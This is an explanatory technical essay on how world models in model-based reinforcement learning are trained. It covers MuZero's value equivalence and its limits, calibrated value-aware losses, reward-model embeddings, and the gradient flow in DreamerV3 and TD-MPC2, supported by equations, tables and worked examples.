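$$\mathcal{M}^{\infty}(\Pi)=\{\tilde m:\ \tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\ \text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\}$$

This set can contain many models even when $\Pi$ includes every possible policy. If the wallpaper in a flat never affects the dust, a model may predict any wallpaper. The models can also be wrong about movement. In a grid world of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues show a properly value-equivalent model in which the agent often moves diagonally, which is impossible in the real grid. The model still gives every policy its correct value because the errors in its dynamics cancel out. They also proved that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, a policy that is optimal in the model is optimal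 in the environment.

MuZero gets a much narrower guarantee. For a simplified version of its loss, and assuming that value errors are reasonably smooth, the same paper proves that

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[L_t]\;\ge\;\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\rVert^2$$

for some constant $C$, where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K}$ applies the model's operator $K$ times. A small loss therefore means that the model is nearly right about one policy, the one the agent already has. The purpose of planning is to find a better one. If the model is wrong about exactly that better policy, the search may pass it over. Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the guarantee by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a loss term for them. Across the 57 Atari games this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score.

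### How accuracy depends on the policy

He et al. measured how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, 30 for one million steps on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land safely, and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent's weights throughout training.

Their measure takes a real state and a sequence of $h$ actions, and compares the rewards that the environment pays with the rewards that the model predicts:

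$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat r_t^{\,k+1}\right|$$

For a whole policy, the measure averages the difference over the sequences that the policy would produce, then takes the absolute value of that average. It doesn't use the value head, so it tests the encoder, dynamics model and reward head without letting the value head compensate for their errors.

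They first tested the easiest case, the policy that had collected the training data. The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily with sequence length, even though no sequence was longer than the unrolls used in training (ten steps, or five for Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

Next they tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic and rarely tried other actions.

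No sensible player would choose many of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested the models on policies worth finding. They used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies that came later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards, and it grew stronger when they extended the evaluation to 50 steps. In practice, the one-policy guarantee leaves the model least reliable for the policies that planning is supposed to discover.

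### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues then examined how these errors affect planning. They replaced the value head's estimates at the ends of the search tree with random play inside the model, so that the value head would not affect the result. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one, testing each with the policy prior and with a uniform prior that treats all actions alike.

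| | Learned model with policy prior | Learned model with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Beats the policy network alone, given enough simulations | Works to some degree, but far worse than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Beats the policy network alone, given enough simulations | Fails completely |
| Breakout | Improves with more simulations but never beats the policy network alone | Fails completely |

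Even with the policy prior, planning in the learned model improved on the policy network much less than planning in the true model did. A prior helps any search with a limited budget because it saves simulations. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt planning more in the learned model than in the true one, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up the difference. This suggests that the prior did more than save simulations.

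He and colleagues concluded that the policy prior also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. They tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found smaller errors in the imagined paths when the prior guided the search. On this reading, the policy helps make the model usable. It determines which data the model trains on, the model becomes accurate for those actions, and the prior then confines the search to them. An engineer who kept the world model but attached a new policy that favored different actions would lose that protection, even though the world model's weights had not changed.

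This co-adaptation happens through the data and doesn't require shared gradients. Any dynamics model trained on its own agent's experience will learn less about actions the agent avoids, even if it predicts states directly. He and colleagues didn't run the same tests on a model that predicts states, so their results don't show that the lack of a state target causes the problem.

### The value head has the same weakness

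In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) kept MuZero's value head and replaced its model. They studied MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robot control and Go on a small board.

In one test they replaced the learned dynamics with the true simulator during search, so the heads scored encoded real states instead of predicted ones. If the value head had adapted to the dynamics model's errors, as in the vacuum cleaner example, using the true states should have made the agent worse. In general the agent did slightly better, with a median gain of about 2 percentage points. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman the score more than doubled with 625 simulations, though the simulator also revealed information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.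 Large compensating errors between the dynamics model and the value head therefore look unlikely in MuZero, at least on familiar tasks. The loss terms at $k=0$ may be the reason, since they train the heads on real states too.

Performance did collapse when Hamrick and colleagues also removed the policy prior and used breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn. It collapsed even with the true simulator, when the value head was the only learned part still in use, so the dynamics model can't have been at fault. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value head makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes. When He and colleagues removed the value head, they found that the dynamics model was also unreliable after such actions. The policy prior hides both defects, so it is hard to tell which is responsible when an agent without it fails.

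Planning mattered mainly during training. Hamrick and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. Agents that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Agents that used the full search during training, both to choose actions and to compute policy targets, but used only the policy network at test time, reached 90.3%. Search at test time was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. This fits the original paper, in which MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation and stopped improving at around 100 simulations.

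Planning also didn't help much on new mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. Searching with the true simulator worked better, but scores still began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Even with perfect dynamics, the agent fell well short of one trained on those mazes directly, because its value head and policy didn't generalise.

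### Why wrong predictions often do no harm

A later study, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), reports more favourable results. Guei, Ju and colleagues trained agents on Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images, to see what the model was predicting. The agents therefore weren't plain MuZero, although the decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength.

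The images confirmed that predictions get worse the further the model unrolls. Board positions stayed recognisable for many steps, but in Atari small moving objects such as balls and ghosts soon blurred or vanished. The search trees in Gomoku also contained impossible positions, with stones placed on occupied points or moves made after the game was over. Although the model had not learned that games end, its value head still gave the right result up to about ten moves past the end of a game.

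Guei and colleagues attribute the strong play to averaging in tree search. An action's score is the mean of many value estimates. In Go, some of these were too high and others too low, so the mean was more accurate than a single estimate. Here one head's errors cancel across many imagined states, unlike in the vacuum cleaner example, where the errors of two modules cancel each other. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a fixed range. A constant bias can also be harmless, because a search only compares actions, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which action scores highest.

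This has limits, because the paper's mathematical argument assumes that the average error shrinks as estimates accumulate, which fails if errors are biased in different directions for different actions. Guei and colleagues also measured the averages along the moves of recorded games, where He and colleagues found MuZero's models most accurate. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations.

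### The case for a model without state targets

MuZero's defenders can reply that much of this criticism applies the wrong standard. The model was designed for planning, so it does not need to be readable or to predict the same latent states that the encoder would produce. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says the learned model's purpose is planning rather than visual prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that the model is correct about value even where it is wrong about observations.

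There is a good theoretical argument for this. A network of limited size can't represent everything, and Grimm and colleagues proved in their first paper that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can select a model that is not value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent one is available. A small network that uses its capacity to model wallpaper may have too little left to model dust. For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Tian and colleagues proved that a MuZero-style method, which learns its dynamics only from costs, finds a controller whose excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the amount of data. It needs more data than methods that learn from full observations, because each cost is a single number.

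The experimental support for leaving out state targets is mixed. VPFlow did worse when its designers added state prediction. But when Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct observations, the model became slightly more accurate and the agent behaved much as before. Guei and colleagues varied the weight on reconstruction and found no clear trend in scores. EfficientZero, a successor of MuZero that learns Atari games from far less data, restores a state target by adding a loss term that keeps predicted and encoded states consistent.

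An impossible stone in a decoded board state isn't necessarily a fault, because a value-equivalent model may predict any number of them. But value equivalence holds only for particular policies and value functions. In experiments by He and colleagues, MuZero's models fell short of value equivalence even for the agent's own policy, and further short for other policies. A change of reward would also introduce value functions that the training never covered. The theorem of Tian and colleagues avoids the difficulty with policies because it assumes data from random control inputs, which try out every direction, whereas MuZero learns mostly from actions its policy already favours.

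## Joint losses that prefer a wrong model or a wrong value function

More varied data would correct some of MuZero's errors about actions it rarely takes, but it wouldn't help if the training loss were lowest at a wrong model or value function. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* proves that this can happen with losses like MuZero's when the dynamics model is stochastic, meaning that it draws its next state at random from a range of possibilities. It can happen even with unlimited data and networks that could represent the correct model and value function.

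### Calibrated losses

Engineers often can't compute the quantity they want to minimise, which is called the target loss. They train on a surrogate loss instead, which they can compute from recorded samples. A surrogate is calibrated if its minimum is never a wrong answer when the right answer is available. More precisely, let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of functions with a target loss of zero, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the functions that the network can represent, including all of $\mathcal{F}^*$. The surrogate is uncalibrated if, for some environment and some such $\mathcal{F}$,

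$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{surrogate}}(f)\big]\not\subseteq\mathcal{F}^*$$

A loss is called uncalibrated if it fails in even one environment, so an engineer can't tell from the label alone how often the problem occurs or how large it is.

The paper studies a family of losses with two settings, $m$ and $b$:

$$L_{m,b}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(V(\hat x^{(m)})-\mathrm{sg}\big([\mathcal{T}^{\,b}V_{\text{tar}}](x^{(m)})\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

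$\hat x^{(m)}$ is the state the model predicts after $m$ steps, and $x^{(m)}$ is the actual state at that step. $\mathcal{T}^{\,b}V_{\text{tar}}$ is a value target like MuZero's, with $b$ real rewards followed by an estimate from $V_{\text{tar}}$, a slowly updated copy of the value head. As before, $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient.

When $m=0$, the model predicts nothing, and the loss is ordinary temporal-difference learning on real states. When $m\ge 1$ and $b=0$, the loss is IterVAML (iterative value-aware model learning), which Amir-massoud Farahmand introduced in 2018. IterVAML trains only the model, by comparing the value of the predicted state with the value of the real one. MuZero uses $m\ge 1$ and $b\ge 1$, and trains the model and the value head with the same error. The TD-MPC agents do the same with $b=1$.

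For one step, the target loss behind IterVAML is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V(\hat x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(x')]\big)^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the model and $p$ the real environment. A model that brings this to zero everywhere is value equivalent for the current policy and value function.

### Why the sampled loss rewards overconfident models

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner pushes against a heavy door. Half the time the door opens and the robot rolls into a storeroom worth 10 grams. Otherwise it stays in a swept corridor worth 0, so the push is worth 5 grams on average. A landing is also worth 5 grams, but pushing the door never leads there.

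The target loss compares two averages, but each recorded push has only one outcome. The sampled loss therefore draws one predicted state $\hat x$ and compares it with one real state $x'$. Write $\hat\mu$ for the model's average predicted value and $\mu$ for the true average. The difference then splits into three parts:

$$V(\hat x)-V(x')=\big[V(\hat x)-\hat\mu\big]+\big[\hat\mu-\mu\big]+\big[\mu-V(x')\big]$$

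Squaring this gives three squares and some cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because the two draws are independent and the first and last brackets each average to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x)-V(x'))^2\big]=\underbrace{(\hat\mu-\mu)^2}_{\text{target loss}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}[V(\hat x)]}_{\text{added penalty}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{p}[V(x')]}_{\text{independent of the model}}$$

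The middle term penalises a model for predicting outcomes with different values, even when the real outcomes differ in the same way. The true model of the door has the right average, but its predictions are worth 0 or 10, so its penalty is 25. A model that always predicts the landing, which is an impossible outcome, has a lower sampled loss because it also has the right average but receives no penalty.

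The landing model isn't wrong about value, since its average is correct, which is why the paper's proof excludes this case. But if the landing is worth 6 grams, always predicting it gives a loss of $(6-5)^2=1$, while the true model's loss is still 25. Training therefore selects a model that is wrong about both the average and the outcomes.

The problem doesn't need a convenient third place, either. The first two terms of the sum combine into a single average over the model's predictions:

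$$(\hat\mu-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}[V(\hat x)]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[(V(\hat x)-\mu)^2\big]$$

This is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the state whose value is closest to $\mu$. If there is no landing and the door opens 60% of the time, the push is worth 6 grams. A model that gives the door a 100% chance of opening yields $(10-6)^2=16$, while the true model yields $0.6\times 16+0.4\times 36=24$. At the minimum, the model puts all its probability on the likelier outcome, and the robot overvalues the push by 4 grams. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* describes such predictions as "too confident" in its summary for general readers.

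Averaging the values of $k$ predicted states before comparing them with the real one divides the penalty by $k$, but no finite number removes it. The paper proposes subtracting it instead. Let $s^2$ be the sample variance of the $k$ predicted values, with $k$ at least 2. The corrected loss, called CVAML, is then

$$\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}V(\hat x_i)-V(x')\Big)^2-\frac{s^2}{k}$$

Ignoring the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the model, the true model of the 60% door now has a loss of 0, and the overconfident model still has a loss of 16. Other value-learning methods have long had a similar variance problem, and correcting it there requires two independent outcomes from the same real state. Recorded data rarely contains two such outcomes, but here the variance comes from the learned model, which can generate as many samples as needed.

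(The variance formula in the paper's main text gives the right correction only for $k=2$. With four samples, which the control experiments below used, it would subtract three times too much. The proof in the appendix subtracts the right amount.)

### Why a perfect model can still spoil the value head

MuZero's loss also trains the value head, which causes a separate problem that a better world model can't solve. Even if the robot used the true dynamics of the door that opens half the time instead of its learned model, training would pair an outcome sampled from those dynamics with the outcome of a recorded push. The two outcomes are independent, so they would differ half the time.

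Whether the model draws the storeroom or the corridor, the recorded outcome is the storeroom half the time, which gives a target of 10, and the corridor the other half, which gives a target of 0. Squared error is lowest at the average target, so the value head learns 5 for both places. That average is correct, but the storeroom's value should be 10 and the corridor's should be 0.

The general formula shows where the bias comes from. Let $g(x)$ be the expected temporal-difference target for state $x$. With the model sample and the real sample drawn independently from the same distribution,

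$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x)-g(\hat x))^2\big]+2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(V(\hat x),g(\hat x)\big)+\text{constant}$$

The first term measures the value head's error. The second is twice the covariance between the learned and correct values, so it grows as the value head better distinguishes good states from bad ones. The correct values, 10 and 0, give no error but a covariance term of 50. Assigning 5 to both states gives an error of 25 and no covariance, which halves the loss.

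A planner that relies on this value head can't distinguish the two places. If a side entrance always led to the storeroom, the robot would value it at 5 grams and prefer a kitchen worth 6. The average is also correct only for the door's old behaviour. If someone oils the hinges and the door opens 90% of the time, the push is worth 9 grams, but even an updated, perfectly accurate world model used with this value head still gives $0.9\times 5+0.1\times 5=5$.

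The effect is usually weaker in a full agent. MuZero also trains its value head on encoded real states, where the target is 10 for the storeroom and 0 for the corridor. If both kinds of training had equal weight, the value head would settle halfway between these targets and the average of 5, at 7.5 for the storeroom and 2.5 for the corridor. The storeroom may also follow other actions whose outcomes have different average values, which would shift its estimate too. The resulting value function assigns values that are too similar to states that could have followed the same action.

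Subtracting another variance term isn't enough here, because it only guarantees that the average over the model's predictions is right. The paper therefore recommends training the model with the corrected IterVAML loss and the value head with a separate, ordinary temporal-difference loss. Temporal-difference learning avoids the mismatch because it pairs each state with what follows that state.

### Deterministic models are calibrated

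MuZero and TD-MPC2 both have deterministic dynamics models, whose predictions have no variance to penalise. The paper classifies the combinations as follows:

| Model | Environment | IterVAML | MuZero | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Stochastic | Deterministic | Uncalibrated, but correctable | Uncalibrated for value updates | Calibrated |
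| Deterministic | Stochastic | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Stochastic | Stochastic | Uncalibrated, but correctable | Uncalibrated for value updates | Calibrated |

The environment makes no difference in this table, although the second row needs a qualification. In a deterministic environment the true model has no variance, so the added penalty doesn't increase its loss. But a stochastic model usually starts training with scattered predictions, and a value head trained on them can learn wrong values before the model becomes precise.

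A deterministic model can be right about a random door because it has to match only the average value. The paper proves that a suitable prediction exists if the state space is connected and compact (a mathematical form of boundedness) and the transitions, encoder and value function are continuous. Somewhere between a latent state worth 0 and one worth 10, there must then be one worth exactly 5, which the model can predict. Like the landing, this state gives the right value but never occurs.

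The proof covers a single step and a single value function, and doesn't guarantee that training will find the right prediction. Adding a state target can also move the model away from it. With squared distance as the penalty, the best deterministic prediction is the average of the encoded outcomes. If the corridor is at $z=0$ and the storeroom at $z=1$, that average is 0.5. Value heads that compute $10z$ and $10z^2$ are both right about the two real places, but at 0.5 the first gives the correct value of 5 and the second gives 2.5. The state target and the value target agree in general only if the value head is linear in the latent state, apart from a constant. In random environments, the state target can therefore introduce value errors even though it corrects hidden errors.

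### Tests on random problems

The researchers first tested the losses on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 50 states and 10 possible successors per state. They varied how random the transitions were, and limited the size of the model so that it often couldn't represent the environment exactly. The policy was fixed and the true rewards were given, so the tests measured only how accurately each method predicted values.

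The variance correction did not help when transitions were nearly deterministic. As transitions became more random, the corrected losses gained an advantage, and CVAML reliably had the lowest value error outside the deterministic problems. It also outperformed a model trained to match the transition probabilities directly, as expected when the model is too small to match all of them.

The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems. The models' predictions were widely spread at first, and the value head never recovered from learning on them. Correcting the loss helped, but in problems with little randomness training still tended to get stuck, because it reduced the differences between state values faster than it reduced the model's variance. This remaining failure supports training the value head separately.

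### Tests on simulated bodies

The second set of experiments used seven tasks from a standard collection of simulated control problems, three with a humanoid body and four with a dog. The agents were based on TD-MPC, with either a deterministic model or one that samples latent states from a Gaussian distribution. All the agents unrolled the model for one step during training and used a state target.

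On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved agents trained with the MuZero-style loss. It made less difference to IterVAML, whose uncorrected loss could bias only the model, and it had little effect on the dog tasks. The number of training runs is 20 in the text but 30 in the figure captions. The scores appear only as graphs, so the size of the improvement is hard to measure.

Measurements inside the agents suggest that the value-side bias mattered more. With IterVAML, the correction made the model's predictions more varied, as the theory predicts, but hardly changed the value-prediction loss. With the MuZero-style loss, the variety of predictions barely changed, yet performance improved. The researchers conjecture that the corrected value updates caused this improvement.

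The best kind of model depended on the task. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because varied predictions make it harder for the critic to exploit the model's errors. On the humanoid tasks, deterministic models trained with IterVAML did best. Removing either the state target or the value-aware loss made the humanoid agents fail completely. This shifts the balance of evidence towards using state targets, at least for hard control tasks, even though they conflict with value targets in random environments.

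In *λ-models*, an earlier paper from the same group, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) tested random environments more directly. They first showed that IterVAML, which had a reputation for diverging, became stable when its model predicted latent states instead of raw observations. They then made a humanoid running task random by adding noise to the actions, with eight training runs per setting. All methods got worse as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, the MuZero-style agent lost its whole advantage over a baseline trained without a value-aware loss, while the IterVAML agent kept some of its advantage.

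Voelcker and colleagues attributed the difference to the bias in MuZero's value updates. But their agents followed TD-MPC's design and so had deterministic models, which the later table lists as calibrated. The later theory therefore doesn't fully explain the earlier result. The state target may have contributed, because it keeps predicted latent states close to the encodings of real ones. If the value head learns an average at a predicted state, its values for similar real states may shift too.

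### Reward heads trained together with embeddings

Developers of language models train a similar pair of parts when they fit a reward model to human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The model encodes the prompt and response as an embedding, and a reward head turns the embedding into a score. There is no dynamics model, so this case concerns only the link between a representation and the head that evaluates it.

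*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed embedding can make the reward head's task harder. Suppose a group prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, which can happen even if each person's preferences are consistent. An embedding that can't distinguish A from C forces them to have equal scores, so the model predicts a tie where most people favour C. An embedding that separates all three removes the forced tie, but the reward head then has to fit the whole cycle, and no scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

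The excess loss, the loss beyond what would remain with perfect knowledge of the group's preferences, is exactly the sum of the loss from merged responses and the loss from cycles. A richer embedding lowers the first but can raise the second. On real ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

One might hope that joint training would find this best size by itself. Dong and colleagues model joint training in rounds. In each round the embedding and reward head are fitted to the current responses, and then each response's share of the data changes according to its score:

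$$\mu_{t+1}(y)\propto\mu_t(y)\,e^{\beta r_t(y)}$$

Here $\mu_t(y)$ is the share of response $y$ in round $t$, $r_t(y)$ is its score, and $\beta>0$ sets how strongly scores affect the shares. If the high-scoring responses are the ones the embedding represents badly, the embedding error grows from one round to the next, even with a good fit to the reward in each round.

The shares of responses in the data also stop changing only when all the remaining responses have the same score. If two responses start with equal shares and keep scores of 1 and 0, with $\beta=1$, their shares become 73% and 27% after one round, then 88% and 12%. Joint training therefore either never settles or settles at a reward that is constant on the remaining data and so no longer ranks the responses.

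This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the data pool the preferences of people who may disagree, that the reward reaches its optimum in every round, and that the shares follow the exponential rule with nothing to hold them near their starting values. The constant reward follows from the exponential rule alone, so it would also appear with a frozen embedding, and it doesn't show that shared gradients cause the collapse. A constant reward isn't always a failure either, because in the two-response example the shares approach a state where only the better response is left and there is nothing to rank.

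Dong and colleagues also ran ten rounds on synthetic preferences, starting from an embedding that treated all responses alike. The total excess loss and the embedding error both rose, while the loss due to cycles rose or fell depending on the embedding's size. They didn't compare this to a run with a frozen embedding, so the changing data could explain the rise without co-adaptation between the embedding and head.

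## Dreamer and TD-MPC2: blocking value gradients or letting them through

Value errors can change a world model only if the training code passes them back to its weights, and designers disagree about whether it should. DreamerV3 trains its world model mainly to reconstruct observations, and its actor and critic then learn from imagined experience. TD-MPC2 does not reconstruct observations, and it sends its value errors back through the dynamics model and encoder. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a third agent, JOWA, which learns many Atari games from recordings of other agents' play. JOWA uses a single transformer, the kind of network behind language models, both to predict the next frame and to estimate values.

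The table lists the losses that update each part.

| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | JOWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Reconstruction, reward, continuation and latent-prediction losses; critic loss on replayed data | Latent-prediction, reward and value losses | Its own image-reconstruction losses, after which it stays frozen |
| Dynamics model | Latent-prediction loss; the other losses above also change its recurrent part | Latent-prediction, reward and value losses | Next-frame, reward, termination and value losses, through the shared transformer |
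| Reward head | Reward loss | Reward loss | Reward loss |
| Value head | Critic losses on imagined and replayed data | Value loss | Value loss |
| Policy | Actor loss on imagined data | Policy loss | No separate policy; a search picks the action with the highest estimated return |

The designs differ mostly in the first two rows. In all three, the reward and value heads each learn from their own loss, and the policy loss does not update the world model.

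### What Dreamer's world model learns from

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. The recurrent state $h_t$ summarises the past, and the network computes it from the previous latent state and action. The second part, $z_t$, is a random sample that the encoder draws after receiving the current observation $x_t$. There are no observations in imagination, so a predictor has to supply $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* trains all of this on replayed experience with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, where

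$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t))\,\Vert\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\,]\big)$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{sg}(p(z_t\mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

The prediction loss has three terms, for reconstructing the observation, predicting the reward $r_t$ and predicting whether the episode continues ($c_t$). The other two losses compare the encoder's distribution $q$ with the predictor's distribution $p$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly $p$ predicts samples from $q$, and is zero if they are identical. Because of the stop-gradients, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ moves the encoder's output, less strongly, towards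 the prediction.

None of these terms contains a value, so they can correct errors that have no effect on value. But the floor of 1 leaves some errors uncorrected. In the vacuum cleaner's hidden error, going left leads to B, but the model predicts D, which is worth the same. If the encoder is almost certain of B and the predictor gives B and D equal chances, the divergence is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. That is below the floor, so if the model predicts everything else almost perfectly, neither loss corrects the mistake. If the predictor gives B only a 5% chance, the divergence is about 3.0 and training does correct it. The floor is meant to concentrate training on reconstruction and reward once latent prediction is already good.

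The reward term makes the world model depend on the task even before any value function exists, to a degree that depends on the term's weight. In Minecraft, the agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and a single number for the reward. According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to one implementation, the reconstruction loss sums the errors over the whole image.

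As an example of this imbalance, suppose the vacuum cleaner's networks are linear and its latent state can hold only one number. A hundred pixels each show the brightness of the wallpaper, and one pixel shows the dust, which also sets the reward. Brightness and dust vary independently, each with a variance of 1. If the latent state stores the brightness, the remaining squared error is 1 for the dust pixel and 1 for the reward. If it stores the dust, the error is 100, or 1 for each wallpaper pixel. Training therefore makes the latent state store the brightness, unless the designer gives the reward loss a weight above 99.

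After the switch, the robot has a better model for its present task but no information about wallpaper, which it would need if the reward ever depended on it. Real latent states hold far more than one number, so the competition is usually less severe. Still, a designer who raises the reward weight is choosing which errors the model may make, much as MuZero's designers did when they left out reconstruction.

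### Training the actor and critic in imagination

To train the actor and critic, DreamerV3 encodes a recorded situation and continues from there without observations. The actor picks an action, the dynamics model produces the next latent state, the reward head predicts the reward, and this repeats for 15 steps. The critic learns to predict the return, which combines the predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates of what follows. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, the actor's loss is

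$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t-V(s_t)}{\max(1,S)}\right)\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the latent state, $R_t$ is the imagined return and $S$ measures how much returns vary. An action becomes more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate. The stop-gradient treats this surplus as a fixed number, and the loss updates only the actor's weights.

Training pushes the actor to increase imagined returns. If the actor's gradients could also change the reward head, training could increase those returns by making the head predict more dust, even if the robot found no more. The critic's targets have a related weakness because the world model produces them in imagination. If critic errors in imagination could change the model, training could reduce those errors by making the model imagine futures that are easy to value, such as ones in which nothing ever earns a reward.

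TD-MPC2 avoids both problems in another way. It computes its value loss along recorded action sequences, using the rewards the environment returned, so the model can't lower the loss by predicting rewards that don't exist. Its policy loss maximises value but changes only the policy.

DreamerV3's separation is incomplete, however, because its critic also trains on replayed trajectories. In PyTorch's implementation, this loss also changes the latent representation if the latent states stay attached to the gradient computation. The original paper's ablation also includes value gradients among the signals that shape the representation. So DreamerV3 blocks gradients from the critic's errors on imagined rollouts, but errors on real data can still affect the encoder and the recurrent state. These real-data errors are tied to real rewards, although their targets also include values that the agent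 has imagined.

### Removing one learning signal at a time

That ablation, on 14 varied tasks, tested which signals the world model needs. The researchers stopped reward and value gradients from shaping the representation in one version, and reconstruction gradients in another. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, while reward and value gradients brought further improvement on some tasks. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of either effect is hard to state.

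The experiment removed reward and value gradients together, so it can't show how much the value gradients contributed. But it shows that a useful latent state can come mostly from a signal that contains no information about the task. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), the *Nature* version, suggests that later agents could therefore pretrain on data without rewards. It also reports that, of the techniques that make training robust, the settings of the latent-prediction losses mattered most.

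This design doesn't seem to hurt DreamerV3's performance much in Atari. With 200 million frames of experience per game, its median score on 57 games was 830% of a human player's, against 693% for MuZero, whose model learns only from rewards, values and policies. On the 20 control tasks with camera images, DreamerV3 averaged 861 points, against 770 for the best of the other agents. These are comparisons of whole agents, which differ in much more than their gradients.

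DreamerV3 was also the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. Every training run found at least one diamond, but at the end of training the agents succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, appears in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). Dreamer 4 also learns its behaviour by reinforcement learning inside the world model, but it learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. When the recordings are fixed, the critic can't affect the world model through its training data, because a new policy can't change which situations the model learns about.

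### Why TD-MPC2 lets value errors through

Hansen and colleagues explain their choice by noting that predicting raw observations far into the future is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. They instead want a model that accurately predicts the returns of action sequences. An error in the predicted return is then evidence that some part of the model needs to change, and the gradient determines which part.

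Such an error has a longer path in TD-MPC2 than in the one-number agent. During training, TD-MPC2 encodes one recorded observation and unrolls the dynamics model for three steps. A value error at the last step passes back through the value head, each application of the dynamics model, and the encoder. Each step counts half as much as the one before it. The latent-prediction loss has a weight of 20, while the reward and value losses have weights of 0.1. These weights don't directly show each loss's relative influence, because the latent-prediction loss is a squared distance and the other two are cross-entropies.

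Values at predicted states matter so much because TD-MPC2's planner looks only three steps ahead and relies on the value head for everything later. Suppose a robot earned a steady reward of 1 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that TD-MPC2 uses for most simulated bodies, its total return would be 100. The first three rewards would contribute only 2.97, so the value head would supply about 97% of the plan's score. A dynamics model would be of little use to this planner if the value head couldn't score its predicted states correctly, however well those predictions matched the next observation.

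Sending these errors through several networks can make training unstable. In the original TD-MPC, gradients sometimes grew without limit and learning collapsed. TD-MPC2 divides its 512 latent numbers into 64 groups of eight and forces the numbers in each group to be positive and add up to 1. Hansen and colleagues found this constraint essential for stable training. It also removes part of the coordinate freedom, since a latent state can no longer double in size. Two training runs can still store the same fact in different places.

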